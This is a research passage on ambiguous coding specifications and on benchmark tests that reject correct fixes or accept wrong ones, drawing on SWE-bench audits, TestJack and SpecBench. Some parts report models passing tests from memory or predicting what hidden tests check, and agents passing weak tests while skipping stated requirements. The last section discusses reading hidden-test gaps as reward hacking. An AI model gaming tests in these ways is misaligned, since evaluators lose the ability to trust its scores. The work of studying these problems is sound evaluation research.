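Builders can draw on more than the author's sentences, and a function's name often clarifies an ambiguous word. Another of Yang and colleagues' blurred problems asks for the strings that "contain given pattern". A pattern could be plain text or a regular expression, a notation in which `a*` stands for any number of a's. Yang and colleagues count the problem as ambiguous, but the function is named `filter_by_substring` and its second argument is `substring`, so a careful reader would search for plain text. Names can also mislead. The function in the duplicates problem is named `remove_duplicates`, which suggests keeping one copy of each repeated item, but the tests require removing every copy.

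Conventions from outside the project can supply a missing rule. *Ambig-SWE* (Vijayvargiya, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) describes a case in which the model Qwen 3 Coder had to correct how a program reads two-digit years, but the summary it was given omitted the rule. The model recalled several conventions, including one that puts the years 69 to 99 in the 1900s and another that uses a moving 50-year window. The model's fix was correct, but these conventions conflict. In 2026, "72" means 1972 under the first and 2072 under a window that allows dates up to 50 years ahead.

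A model may also answer a public task correctly because it has memorized the solution. *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)* (Trinh, Elfeki and colleagues, 2026) avoided the collection that this task came from because leading models had memorized many of its problems.

Trinh and colleagues removed necessary facts from coding tasks and database questions, and let agents ask for them. They found that exploring a large codebase drew agents toward plausible but wrong programs. In the follow-up *HiL-Dynamics*, Trinh, Luu and colleagues (2026) told the coding agent Claude Code to ask even when the existing code implied an answer. Its success rate rose by 22%. But the benchmark's makers had made sure that the missing facts appeared nowhere in the code, so the agent could not have inferred them from it. In an ordinary project, the same rule would lead the agent to ask many questions that the code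 already answers.

Examples are usually the best evidence of what an author wants, provided that the competing interpretations give different outputs for them. However, some language models fail to use examples even when they show which interpretation is right.

### Grouping programs by what they do

Jia, Morris and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Repair of Ambiguous Natural Language Requirements*, used a simple way to expose rival readings. They had a model write 20 programs from the same text, ran them all on the same inputs, and put programs with identical outputs into one group. Several groups suggest that the text has several readings, although a group can also result from an ordinary bug. The spread across groups has a standard measure, *semantic entropy*:

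SE = −Σ p log p

The sum covers all the groups, and p is the share of programs in each. The entropy is zero if every program behaves the same way, and 0.69 (with natural logarithms) if the programs split evenly into two groups.

One problem includes the instruction "swap cases of all letters, replace all vowels". Of the programs that the model DeepSeek-V3 wrote, 10% performed both steps on the vowels, while 90% changed the case of consonants only. The entropy of this split is 0.33. An example in the problem text shows that the 10% were right.

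A second problem closely resembles the duplicates task. It asks the builder to delete "repeating" connections from a network, and its example shows that every copy should be deleted. All 20 programs kept the first copy. The entropy was zero, as it would be for a perfectly clear text, yet every program failed an example that the model had been given.

For this reason, Jia and colleagues' tool, SpecFix, checks the programs against the examples as well as against each other. If one group passes the examples, the tool has the model reword the text to favor that group. If none does, the model repairs a program until it passes, then rewords the text to match. For the network problem, SpecFix added "Only keep connections that appear exactly once in the input", after which the model's programs were all correct.

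In tests with GPT-4o, DeepSeek-V3 and Qwen2.5-Coder, SpecFix changed about 24% of the task descriptions in HumanEval+ and MBPP+. On those descriptions, the proportion of programs that passed the hidden tests rose by about a third. For GPT-4o on HumanEval+, rewording only to reduce entropy raised the overall pass rate by 0.9%, rewording only to match the examples raised it by 4.2%, and doing both raised it by 6.8%. Making a model's programs agree with each other therefore helped little without evidence from the specification's author. Since the examples were part of the specification, the models already had the information they needed about the required behavior, and the original failures were mostly the models' errors.

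### The damage from each kind of ambiguity

Yang and colleagues measured the opposite change, from clear text to unclear text. They took 1,304 tasks from HumanEval+ and BigCodeBench, which uses code libraries more heavily, and had a language model write four less clear versions of each: one lexical, one syntactic, one semantic and one vague, meaning that it omits a detail. People checked every version of 328 of the tasks. Six models then wrote five programs for each text, which were graded with the original tests. The table shows the percentage of programs that passed on the 164 HumanEval+ tasks, followed by the change in percentage points for each kind of unclear version.

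| Model | Original text | Lexical | Syntactic | Semantic | Vague |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CodeLlama | 33.7 | −4.4 | −2.9 | −2.3 | −7.1 |
| Qwen-2.5-Coder | 69.2 | −6.6 | −3.8 | −2.9 | −9.2 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 81.2 | −4.0 | −2.3 | −7.1 | −11.5 |
| Claude 3.5 | 76.7 | −8.7 | −31.1 | −2.4 | −8.8 |
| GPT-4 | 72.7 | −8.8 | −3.7 | −6.3 | −12.6 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 77.7 | −1.1 | −1.6 | −4.0 | −4.4 |

Vagueness hurt performance the most for five of the six models, which makes sense because it removes information. One vague version asks for the product of a number's digits, while the original asks for the product of its odd digits. For 3526, the vague version gives 180, but the tests require 15. Without the word "odd", a model has no way to know the requirement, so failing this version doesn't show that it is bad at inference.

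More surprisingly, the models still often passed on the vague versions, with DeepSeek-V3 passing about 70% of the time. Some deleted details were probably easy to guess, but HumanEval has been public since 2021, and a model trained on its solutions could supply "odd" from memory.

Some of the larger drops are hard to interpret. On BigCodeBench, GPT-4's pass rate fell by 27 to 32 points for each of the four kinds of blurring, while no other model lost more than about 10. These drops are similar enough that they may have a common cause, such as the format of the rewritten prompts. Over all the tasks, blurring lowered the models' pass rates by an average of 7.2 points, or about 4.4 without GPT-4's BigCodeBench results. Claude 3.5's 31-point drop on syntactic ambiguity is just as isolated. All six models date from January 2025 or earlier, so the sizes of these effects are out of date.

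Blurring also made the models less consistent. Two of GPT-4's programs for the same HumanEval+ text differed on at least one test 14% of the time with the original wording and 28% with the blurred wording. For DeepSeek-V3, the rate rose from 7% to 17%. Disagreement is therefore a useful warning of ambiguity, but it has other causes too, since GPT-4's programs sometimes differed even when the text was clear.

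### What answers do to success rates

A builder who can ask questions doesn't have to rely on guesses. Vijayvargiya and colleagues tested this on 500 bug reports from SWE-bench Verified, a subset of SWE-bench whose descriptions people had checked for clarity. GPT-4o shortened each report so that it conveyed the general problem without enough detail to solve it. Agents then worked from the short report alone, the short report with a chance to question a simulated user, or the full report. The simulated user was also GPT-4o, which had the full report and could answer only from that report.

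Asking questions helped every model, raising success rates by up to 74% over the short report alone. With answers, Claude Sonnet 4 reached 89% of its success rate with full reports, Claude Sonnet 3.5 about 80%, and Llama 3.1 only 54%. Some of the gain came from the simulated user telling models which files needed changing, which is separate from what the author intended. Sonnet 3.5 solved 60% of the tasks where it obtained this information and 38% of the others. For Sonnet 4, which was better at finding the files itself, the figures were 67% and 61%.

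*Ask or Assume* (2026) let the system decide whether to ask, whereas the prompt in the previous experiment told agents to ask. The system used one agent to detect missing information and another to write the code. With Claude Sonnet 4.5, it solved 69.4% of a similar set of shortened reports, compared with 61.2% for a single agent.

More recent work starts from much shorter requests. Chen, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Guess, Just Ask*, reduced 341 descriptions of games, small apps and websites to requests of about ten words each. The full descriptions averaged 193 separate requirements each. The researchers then had the coding agent Codex, running GPT-5.6 Sol, build each program from one of three texts: the short request, a requirements document the model wrote from the request alone, or a document it wrote after questioning a simulated user. The scores run from 0 to 1.

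| Type of program | Short request | Model's own document | Document after questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Games | 0.01 | 0.27 | 0.42 |
| Small apps | 0.45 | 0.54 | 0.94 |
| Websites | 0.27 | 0.38 | 0.66 |

The middle column is some of the best evidence that intended behavior can be derived. The user had supplied nothing new, so the improvement came from requirements the model could already infer but didn't act on until it wrote them down. The last column shows how much remained that it couldn't infer or hadn't thought of.

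The size of that last gain should be treated with some caution, because Chen and colleagues reconstructed the full requirements partly from the benchmarks' grading rubrics and test cases, and the simulated user answered from those requirements. The agent was therefore learning what the graders would check as well as what a user might want. For the same reason, letting an agent ask questions would make many hidden tests fairer, but a real customer may not know the answers.

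The quality of the documents also depended on the kind of user. Chen and colleagues scored each requirement 1 if the model's document covered it, 0 if it was left out and −1 if it was contradicted. GPT-5.6 Sol's documents averaged 0.84 with a user who gave precise answers, 0.68 with one who answered vaguely and 0.66 with one who kept changing the requirements. Gemini 3.1 Pro asked the most productive questions, a third of which revealed at least one requirement, but its documents averaged only 0.36. GPT-5.6 Sol's documents were the best, averaging 0.73 overall, although only a fifth of its questions revealed a requirement. Its documents were also the best when no model could ask questions, so much of its advantage came from what it could infer. GPT-5.6 Sol also played the user, which may have helped it in the conversations.

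Answers help less when they come late. In *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right*, Gulati, Gupta and colleagues (2026) gave agents missing information at different points in long tasks. An answer about the goal lost nearly all its value once the agent was 10% of the way through, while an answer about the input data stayed useful until about halfway. Agents that asked after the midpoint did worse than if they had never asked.

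### When models notice that something is missing

Agents often don't ask for clarification even when they can. In an example from *ClarEval* (2026), models were told to "organize" a list of records. The strongest model asked whether this meant sorting, and in which direction. A weaker model sorted the records by identity number and presented the result as finished.

Vijayvargiya and colleagues gave agents a mix of full and shortened reports and checked whether they asked any questions in their first three turns. Under a neutral prompt that allowed questions, Claude Sonnet 4 asked none for 44% of the shortened reports. When the prompt stressed that success depended on asking, that figure fell to 18%, and the model asked unnecessarily for only 3% of the full reports. Qwen 3 Coder asked no questions under any prompt. Llama 3.1 asked almost equally often for full and shortened reports.

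When asked directly whether a text is ambiguous, models make the opposite error and flag too many. In Yang and colleagues' study, Claude 3.5 recognized 97% of the lexical ambiguities on HumanEval+, but only about half of the texts it flagged were ambiguous. Since half of the texts were ambiguous, it could have done about as well by flagging everything. GPT-4o also flagged too many when Jia and colleagues told it to find and fix ambiguous problems. It rewrote 63% of HumanEval+ and 83% of MBPP+, and its pass rate fell by about two points on each.

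Many gaps become visible only after work has begun. In one HiL-Bench database task, an agent must count the "quick pit stops", and it has to look through the data to learn that nobody has defined "quick". When Trinh and colleagues prevented Claude Opus 4.6 from exploring the database, the share of gaps it asked about fell from 61% to 11%. An agent that asks all its questions at the start will therefore miss most gaps of this kind.

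HiL-Bench is the hardest of these tests. Each of its 300 tasks has three to five gaps, and agents have three attempts. Four models solved 67–85% of the software tasks when given all the information, but 1–9% when they had to decide for themselves what to ask. On database questions, the range fell from 86–91% to 5–39%.

These figures exaggerate how badly agents handle ordinary requests. Trinh and colleagues kept only tasks that models almost never solved without asking, so guessing rarely worked. An agent also had to resolve every gap to pass. One that noticed each of four gaps 80% of the time would notice all four only 41% of the time. But the models were far below 80%, and on software tasks none asked about more than 36% of the gaps.

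Better instructions help some agents much more than others. In the follow-up, Codex with GPT-5.5 went from solving 7% of the tasks to 53% after Trinh and colleagues gave it detailed guidance and told it that it would fail if it didn't ask. The best instructions for Claude Code with Claude Opus 4.7 raised its success only from 3% to 15%. Codex's large improvement suggests that it could recognize many of the gaps but didn't stop to ask about them without those instructions. *CONTRA* (2026), which presents a method that separates finding possible questions from deciding which ones are worth asking, also reports that agents often miss necessary questions when the model makes that decision.

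An agent that doesn't ask may have overlooked the gap, or noticed it and judged its own guess good enough. Its finished program will usually look the same in both cases.

### Why agreement between models is weak evidence

The 20 programs for the network problem agreed with each other but not with the author, as did the 30 attempts at the Textual task. Such agreement adds little evidence about what the author wants, even when the shared reading is right.

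Suppose that 90% of authors who write "remove duplicates" want one copy kept, and that a model always reads the phrase that way. If we sample 20 programs from the model, all of them will keep one copy whatever the author wants, so their agreement shouldn't change our 90% estimate that the author wants one copy kept. If each program instead had an independent 70% chance of matching what the author wants, agreement among all 20 would favor the shared reading by about 23 million to one. Programs from one model are much closer to the first case because they all come from the same learned habits, and 20 samples can reveal those habits in detail without adding any information about the author.

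Using several models helps only to the extent that their assumptions differ. Leading models learn from much of the same public code, in which functions that remove duplicates usually keep one copy. When Jia and colleagues had one model reword texts and gave the new versions to the other models, those models' pass rates rose by 9.6% on average, which suggests that the models had shared some misreadings. People also share misreadings, as did the 15 navigation teams that left out the same values. Shared misreadings are also a problem for audits such as TestJack that use models as stand-ins for competent readers.

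Disagreement among a model's programs is more informative than agreement. If the programs fall into two groups, at most one group does what the author wants, and any input on which the groups give different outputs makes a good question. An author who sees that [1, 2, 2, 3] could become [1, 2, 3] or [1, 3] can choose between them without explaining what "duplicate" means. ClarifyGPT, an earlier tool, generates its questions from such differences. It would have generated no questions about the network problem, because all 20 programs gave the same wrong answer.

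## How often benchmark tests demand what the task never states

A builder's wrong guess about an open detail does no harm unless a test checks that detail. Benchmark tests check many such details because the programmers who wrote them usually had one particular fix in mind. When programmers repair a bug in an open-source project, they add tests to the same change to show colleagues that the fix works and to catch later edits that break it. Because they know what their fix does, the easiest test to write calls their new functions and checks for the results those functions now return. Such tests suit the project, which needs only one fix, but benchmarks in SWE-bench's format also use them to grade fixes that other builders write from the original bug report. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, an audit from July 2026, gives this as one reason such tests can be too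 strict.

A task from Django, a Python framework for building websites, is a typical case. Django's `SelectDateWidget` lets visitors choose a date from menus for the year, month and day. According to the bug report, it crashed when a request contained a very large number for one of these. The hidden test requires the exact result "0-0-0" for such input, which does not appear in the report. In *Spec-Test Coverage Gap*, Aggarwal and Hu describe another fix that returns the numbers the visitor submitted, as the widget already does for other invalid dates. This fix stops the crash but fails the test, so a builder who followed the existing code could do worse than one who ignored it.

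In one SWE-Bench Pro task, the tests contradict the instruction. The task is to turn table-of-contents entries into lines of text, and the instruction specifies the layout, including the exact spacing. Its examples start with one space, as in `" | Chapter 1 | 1"`, but the hidden tests require two, so code that follows the instruction exactly fails.

Some unstated details come from conversations that the builder never sees. A user of scikit-learn, a Python library for machine learning, reported that one function ignored its `copy` setting and asked, "Is there anything I am missing?" The developers decided to phase the setting out. The hidden test requires a warning with their exact wording, including the version numbers 0.22 and 0.24, which they settled while discussing the change. OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024) gives this as its example of a task that an agent could hardly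 ever solve.

Other tests check for fixes to problems the task doesn't describe. In the mathematics library SymPy, one change fixed three reported faults in a function that solves equations about remainders. The benchmark's description covers only one of these faults, but the tests cover all three. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports that models often fixed the described fault correctly and then failed the tests for the other two.

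Tests can also require names that the task never states, such as pylint's `get_annotation`. *Between Spoilers and Guesswork* (2026) describes missing names as especially relevant to benchmarks whose tasks add features, because a new function's name may not appear in the existing code.

### The screening behind SWE-bench Verified

In 2024, OpenAI hired 93 developers with Python experience to review 1,699 randomly chosen SWE-bench tasks. Three developers separately rated each task, on a scale from 0 to 3, for how underspecified its description was and whether its tests might reject valid solutions. On each criterion, the most severe of the three ratings counted, and a 2 or 3 meant that the task was unfit for use.

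By this standard, 38.3% of the tasks had underspecified descriptions and 61.1% had tests that might reject a correct solution. OpenAI discarded 68.3% of the tasks for these or other serious faults. SWE-bench Verified consists of 500 of the tasks that remained.

These percentages probably overstate how many tasks were unfair, because one developer's objection was enough to flag a task. If each of the three developers independently objected to 10% of the sound tasks, 27% of those tasks would draw at least one objection. OpenAI gave the developers time to study the code, but they didn't necessarily know the projects beforehand, so they may have objected to details that a regular contributor would consider settled. OpenAI itself called the filtering "likely to be overzealous", which is acceptable when the aim is to choose good tasks.

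The screening still seems to have removed many nearly impossible tasks. With the best available set-up, GPT-4o solved 33.2% of the Verified tasks, compared with 16% of those in the original benchmark. Its success rate also rose among tasks of similar estimated difficulty, so the improvement did not come only from keeping easier tasks.

### The tasks that models kept failing

By early 2026, the best score on Verified had risen only from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months. To find out whether the remaining failures were due to the models or the tasks, OpenAI selected the 138 tasks that its model o3 had not consistently solved in 64 attempts. At least six experienced engineers reviewed each task, and another team checked every fault they reported.

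At least 59.4% of the 138 tasks had serious faults in their tests or descriptions. In 35.5%, the tests enforced particular implementation details, as in the pylint task. In 18.8%, they checked functions that the description left out, as in the SymPy task. Another 5.1% had miscellaneous faults.

The 59.4% figure covers only tasks that OpenAI chose from Verified because a strong model tended to fail them. The 82 faulty tasks make up 16.4% of the whole benchmark. The true share could be higher, because a test can require an unstated detail and still be easy to pass if most builders happen to make the same choice as the test's author.

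The audit also shows that some models passed unfair tests from memory. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI had judged almost impossible. In one of them, the tests require a new setting, `edit_only`, which the description doesn't explicitly specify. While working on the task, the model recalled from its training that Django had added this setting around version 4.1, and it predicted that hidden tests would check the new behavior. OpenAI stopped reporting Verified scores and recommended SWE-Bench Pro instead.

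### Agents and engineers review SWE-Bench Pro

OpenAI withdrew that recommendation in July 2026 after auditing the 731 public tasks of SWE-Bench Pro. An automated filter flagged 286 tasks as suspicious based on their instructions, tests and failed attempts. Two groups then reviewed those tasks separately.

In the first review, AI agents investigated each task several times. They could search the project's code and run the tests, which helped them distinguish gaps that nearby code would fill from gaps that nothing would fill. A researcher read their findings and made the final decision. In total, 200 tasks, or 27.4% of the benchmark, were judged broken. In the second review, five software engineers read each task's problem statement, tests and reference solution and formed an opinion before seeing the automated analysis. They judged 249 tasks broken, or 34.1%. OpenAI's summary figure is about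 30%.

The engineers and agents disagreed more about what was wrong with a task than about whether it was broken. "Not broken" was never the engineers' most common verdict on a flagged task, but the faults they chose overlapped with the agents' in only 74% of cases. Engineers also named several faults for one task more often. The two groups disagreed most about weak tests, which the engineers considered the main fault in 9.4% of the benchmark and the agents in 4.1%.

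An estimate of how often tests demand too much should exclude weak tests. Subtracting them leaves about 23% by the agents' count and 25% by the engineers'. The subtraction is rough because a task can have several faults, but it suggests that the two groups largely agreed on how common unfair failures are. Both figures could be too low, since neither group reviewed the 445 tasks that the filter did not select.

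Models' scores on the benchmark had meanwhile risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. If nearly a quarter of the tasks were unfair, a model that solved every fair task and no others would score about 77%. The best model must therefore have passed some tasks that the reviewers considered unfair, whether by inference, luck, memory or finding the solution online.

### Would every correct fix pass?

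Each new benchmark needs its own expert review, which is expensive. In November 2026, Aggarwal and Hu tested whether language models could do these reviews using only the specification and the tests. They asked the models to imagine competent developers who work on the project and have read the specification, but haven't seen the tests or the original fix. The models had to judge whether, if each developer wrote a correct fix, all of the fixes would pass the tests.

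The answer is a score from 1 to 4. The examples below come from the instructions that Aggarwal and Hu gave the models.

| Score | What the tests check | Bug report | Test |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | What the specification describes | Clearing a queue leaves items behind | The cleared queue is empty |
| 2 | Also what a careful reader would infer | 2.5 rounds to 2 instead of 3 | −2.5 must round to −3 too |
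| 3 | One of several valid results | An unknown format should give a clear error | The error has one exact wording |
| 4 | How the programmer wrote the fix | Saving a name that contains an emoji crashes | A private function replaces the emoji with "?" |

A score of 1 or 2 means that every reasonable correct fix would pass the tests, and a 3 or 4 means that at least one would fail. Each task got the lower of the scores given by two models, Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol, so it counted as overspecified only if both gave it at least a 3.

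To measure how often this procedure goes wrong, Aggarwal and Hu used tasks whose answers were already known. They took 112 tasks that OpenAI had left out of Verified because all three developers thought the tests might reject valid solutions, and 75 SWE-Bench Pro tasks that other researchers had repaired for overly narrow tests. For sound tasks, they used 157 from Verified that no developer had objected to and that at least 90% of the top 30 submissions had solved with noticeably different code. They wrote their instructions using 138 of the 344 tasks and kept the other 206 for the final check.

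In that check, the two models flagged 89% of the overspecified tasks and 4% of the sound ones. They caught 97% of the tasks excluded from Verified but only 78% of those from SWE-Bench Pro. Aggarwal and Hu explain that the Pro specifications are longer and state names and messages explicitly, so they cover more of what the tests check. The second model mainly helped prevent false alarms, since GPT-6.1 Sol alone flagged 18% of the sound tasks.

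The 4% consists of four tasks, and it isn't obvious that the models were wrong about them. One test requires a list to be in a fixed order after duplicates are removed, and another requires an exact error message. The specifications leave these choices open, yet nearly every submission did what the tests expected. Aggarwal and Hu count a test as overspecified if a reasonable fix *could* fail it, so these tests qualify. Under the derivability assumption, however, a requirement that nearly every builder meets without being told may well be inferable. A test can therefore fail Aggarwal and Hu's stricter standard and still be acceptable under the derivability assumption.

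The procedure flagged 117 of the 500 Verified tasks (23%) and 258 of the 731 public SWE-Bench Pro tasks (35%). The flagged Pro tasks were also worse, with 45% scoring 4, compared with a third of the flagged Verified tasks. Adjusting the Verified figure for the measured error rates gives an estimate of 21–23%. But those error rates come from clear-cut tasks, and the models probably make more mistakes on borderline ones. The false-alarm rate for SWE-Bench Pro is unknown because nobody has a set of Pro tasks known to be sound.

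The 35% figure is well above the 23–25% that OpenAI's reviewers found once weak tests are set aside. Part of the difference may come from the stricter question, and part may arise because Aggarwal and Hu didn't give the models the project's code. A model can't recognize that a detail follows an established convention if the convention appears only in a file it hasn't read. OpenAI's filter may also have missed some faulty tasks, so the true rate could be anywhere between the two estimates or somewhat outside them.

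Agents did much worse on the flagged tasks. On average, 31% of the top 30 submissions solved a flagged Verified task, while 88% solved one that the models hadn't flagged. Difficulty explains only some of this gap. The rates were 41% and 93% among tasks that developers expected to take less than 15 minutes, and 16% and 68% among those expected to take more than an hour.

### Regrading the failures with looser tests

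A low success rate doesn't prove that the failed programs were correct, so Aggarwal and Hu loosened the flagged tests and regraded old submissions. They collected 2,186 failed *patches*, sets of edits submitted by agents, from 108 flagged tasks. Each patch had failed only the tests of the fix itself and broken nothing else in the project.

Claude Opus 5.5 received the specification, the tests, the reference solution and both models' criticisms, but none of the patches. The researchers asked it to loosen only the requirements that the specification left open, and it could decline if it judged the tests fair. They accepted a looser test only if the unrepaired code still failed it, the reference solution passed, and every patch that had passed the old tests passed the new ones. The model produced acceptable tests for 93 tasks and declined the other 15. With these tests, 1,331 of the 2,186 patches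 (61%) passed.

Some of the rescued patches are plainly good. In one Django task, a form has to limit the length of a username in its HTML. The original test requires the program to store the limit as the number 255. Many patches stored it as the text "255", as Django does elsewhere, which produced identical HTML. In a pylint task, the person who filed the bug report asked the developers to store data under `~/.local/share`, but the hidden test requires a different folder, meant for temporary files. None of the top 30 submissions had passed the original test, but all 30 passed the looser one.

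Looser tests will let more programs through even if the original tests were fair, so the 61% has to be compared with a baseline. Aggarwal and Hu ran the same procedure on 79 tasks that neither model had flagged. In one version, they told Claude that the tests were sound but that it must loosen one requirement anyway. In another, they gave it no criticisms and allowed it to decline. They also ran this second version on the flagged tasks.

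| Tasks | Instructions to the model | Failed patches | Passed looser tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | Use the criticisms, decline if they are wrong | 2,186 | 61% |
| Flagged | No criticisms, decline if the tests are fair | 2,186 | 49% |
| Not flagged | No criticisms, decline if the tests are fair | 417 | 0% |
| Not flagged | Loosen one requirement | 417 | 29% |

The 29% is the most useful comparison because it shows how many failures disappear when someone weakens fair tests. Five tasks accounted for 96 of the 120 patches that passed, and on the other 74 tasks only 8% of the patches passed. Aggarwal and Hu read a few patches from each of those five tasks. In four of the tasks, the patches had fixed the reported case but missed a closely related one, so the loosened tests had wrongly passed them.

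Claude changed no tests in the unflagged group, but the same model had helped decide which tasks belonged in that group. The 0% is therefore less impressive than it looks, because it partly reflects the model's consistency with its own earlier judgments.

Even on the flagged tasks, a patch that passes a looser test may still be wrong. For example, the new pylint test would also accept `/tmp/pylint`, a folder that the bug report gives no reason to use. Aggarwal and Hu therefore treat their results as an upper limit on how many correct patches the original tests rejected. The true share is probably below 61%, but the clear examples and the gap between the two groups make a small share unlikely.

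### Tests that accept too much

Correcting only the unfair failures would raise every score, including those of programs that passed because the tests were weak. *TestJack* looks for these undeserved passes. An AI agent divides the instruction into requirements, examines a program that has passed the official tests, and writes new tests for any requirement it suspects the program of breaking. It keeps a test only if the reference solution passes it and the program fails it. A second agent then decides whether the instruction calls for the tested behavior, without using the reference solution to infer requirements.

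Yao and colleagues audited 4,487 passing programs this way and refuted 1,545 (34.4%). Counting those programs as failures lowers the success rate across all attempts from 50.6% to 33.2%.

| Benchmark | Origin of the tests | Passing programs | Refuted |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSWE | Written for the benchmark | 2,848 | 43.5% |
| SkillsBench | Written for the benchmark | 55 | 18.2% |
| SWE-Marathon | Written for the benchmark | 28 | 53.6% |
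| SWE-bench Verified | Taken from the original fix | 805 | 7.6% |
| SWE-Bench Pro | Taken from the original change | 751 | 29.2% |

The overall rate mostly reflects DeepSWE, which accounts for four-fifths of the refuted programs. Its makers wrote the tests by hand. They tried to accept any valid implementation, which may have made weak tests more likely. The tasks are also long, so a program has more requirements to miss. The low rate on Verified, 7.6%, suggests that unfair failures are the larger problem there.

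A SWE-Bench Pro task from Navidrome, a music server, shows how little an official test can check. The instruction explicitly requires a new database column to store a record of each album's image files. The only graded test checks whether a scan of a folder finds the file `cover.jpg`. GPT-5.6 Sol's program passed because it found the file, even though it never created the column and so had nowhere to store the result. Navidrome's existing database tests fail on this program, but the benchmark doesn't run them.

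In a task from Open Library, an online book catalogue, a program has to move users' notes between records and report how many moves failed because of conflicts. One program reported a single failure no matter how many conflicts occurred. The official test includes exactly one conflict, so the program passed.

### When most models skip a requirement

If a passing program lacks some behavior that the instruction never mentions, an auditor has to decide whether the builder should have known to include it. Yao and colleagues decide this by looking at what other models did.

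If the agent can quote a clause that states the requirement, a program that violates it is wrong, even if many others violate it too. If there is no such clause, the researchers count how many models usually omit the requirement from their passing programs. If more than half do, the researchers call the requirement ambiguous and blame the instruction. Otherwise, they call it inferable and blame the program.

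Suppose six models have passed the tests for a task to remove duplicates from a list, and the instruction doesn't specify whether to leave the original list unchanged. If two models usually change the list, the rule treats leaving it unchanged as inferable, and their programs fail the audit. If four models usually change it, the same programs pass. Counting models instead of programs prevents one model with many attempts from dominating the result.

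The rule has the advantage of testing what readers do instead of asking a reviewer who already knows the answer. But Yao and colleagues admit that "Skipping is not the same as ambiguity." An agent may understand an unstated requirement and ignore it, because training rewarded only behavior that tests checked or because its instructions told it to make small changes. Models may also misread a clear text in the same way. In either case, the rule excuses programs that should fail.

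The rule can also fail in the other direction. If most models have memorized a public project's code, they may all supply a detail that the instruction doesn't hint at, as GPT-5.2 did with `edit_only`. Under the rule, that detail would count as inferable, and a model that had never seen the code would be at fault for omitting it. The result also depends on which models take part. A single model can't provide a meaningful majority, and all the audited programs from Verified and SWE-Bench Pro came from GPT-5.6 Sol.

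By this rule, 29 of DeepSWE's 113 tasks have at least one ambiguous requirement, as do three of the 13 SkillsBench tasks and both SWE-Marathon tasks. These figures aren't comparable with the 23% and 35% for overspecified tests. The official tests never check the ambiguous requirements that TestJack found, so no builder lost a mark because of them. But the figures show that instructions written specially for a benchmark also leave gaps, and later tests that check those gaps could fail builders unfairly.

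A test that exposes a real fault in one program can penalize a legitimate choice in another. A reduced version of TestJack runs the tests written for a few programs on all the other programs for the same task. On DeepSWE, SkillsBench and SWE-Marathon, it refuted 1,863 passing programs, but the full audit had refuted only 49% of those. Yao and colleagues attribute the disagreement mainly to underspecified instructions.

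An earlier method, PatchDiff, compares programs without deciding in advance what the instruction requires. It generates tests on which an agent's patch and the reference solution behave differently, and reviewers then judge whether each difference is an error. According to Yao and colleagues, reviewers could confirm that the agent was wrong in only 28.6% of the differing patches they examined, and most couldn't be judged either way. PatchDiff searches for differences, so it will find many obscure cases that no author considered. Still, reviewers who had both programs and the task often couldn't tell which behavior the author wanted. A benchmark that treated the reference solution as the standard would have failed all the differing patches.

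### Scores and rankings

A faulty test can change every score without changing the ranking. All 30 leading submissions failed the pylint task about folders, and all 30 passed the looser test, so correcting the fault would give each of them one more point. The ranking changes only if some submissions pass an unfair test while others fail it.

Tests in Verified demand unstated behavior often enough to affect scores and rankings. If every patch that passed Aggarwal and Hu's looser tests counted as a success, each of the top 30 submissions would gain between 33 and 60 tasks, and the largest gain would raise a score by 12 percentage points. Loosening the unflagged tests adds only two to six tasks. Loosening the flagged tests would change the rank of 28 of the 30 submissions, by up to ten places.

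A shift of ten places is less dramatic than it sounds, because the submissions started with nearly equal scores. Only five tasks separated the 12th from the 19th, and 43 separated the first from the last. Their gains differed by as much as 27 tasks, enough to reorder submissions with close scores. The old and new rankings are still similar, with a rank correlation of about 0.87, where 1 would mean the same order and 0 no relation. The original top five would all stay in the top seven.

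Stricter tests change the rankings by a similar amount. *SWE-ABS* (2026) presents a method that generates plausible but wrong patches that pass the existing tests, then adds tests to reject them. It strengthened the tests for 251 of Verified's 500 tasks. The new tests rejected 2,184 of 11,041 patches. All of the top 30 submissions changed rank, and the rank correlation was 0.82. The top five lost an average of 14.56 percentage points. The submission Bloop, ranked 25th under the official tests, rose to 14th under these stricter tests but would fall to 28th under Aggarwal and Hu's looser ones.

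Attempts to repair weak tests can create overspecified ones, and some of the patches that *SWE-ABS* rejected may have been correct. Its tests take expected answers from the reference solution, and Yao and colleagues point out that such tests can penalize choices the instruction leaves open, such as the wording of an error message. On the three benchmarks where Yao and colleagues compared the methods, their own audit agreed with only half of the *SWE-ABS* rejections.

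Small differences in rank on Verified therefore mean little, while large ones probably reflect a real difference in performance on these tasks. The scores themselves are harder to correct, because wrongly rejecting good programs lowers them, wrongly accepting bad ones raises them, and neither study adjusted for both errors. If a benchmark wrongly rejects 50 good programs and wrongly accepts 50 bad ones, its score is correct even though it misgraded 100 programs.

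## Reading a hidden-test failure as reward hacking

Unfair tests matter most when people treat failures as evidence of misconduct, as Zhao and colleagues do in SpecBench. They measure the gap between pass rates on visible and hidden tests. This is easy to compute, and nobody has to read the agent's code, which can run to tens of thousands of lines.

### The gap between visible and hidden tests

SpecBench contains 30 tasks in which an agent builds an entire program. They range from a JSON parser, with a reference solution of about 1,500 lines, to an operating system kernel of about 110,000 lines. The agent receives a written specification, some starter code and an average of 59 visible tests, each of which checks one feature. It repeatedly edits its program and runs these tests. When it finishes, the researchers run an average of 93 hidden tests, which combine the features. For example, one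 task asks for a SQL database, which stores tables of data and answers queries about them. Its visible tests check separately whether the program can join two tables, group rows and filter the groups. A hidden test may require all three in one query.

For each program, Zhao and colleagues calculate

Δ = visible pass rate − hidden pass rate

A program that passes 90% of the visible tests and 60% of the hidden ones has a gap of 30 percentage points. A gap of zero is interpreted as no hacking, and a positive gap as "the agent gaming the proxy", where the proxy is the visible test score.

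They argue that the hidden tests add no requirements to those in the specification and the visible tests, so a program that meets the specification will pass both suites. If so, a program that passes the visible tests but fails the hidden ones doesn't meet the specification. But this doesn't show that the agent gamed the tests, since programmers often fall short of a specification without gaming anything. Calling the failure reward hacking therefore requires evidence that the hidden tests add no requirements and that the agent fell short because it was pursuing the visible score.

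### Do the hidden tests add requirements?

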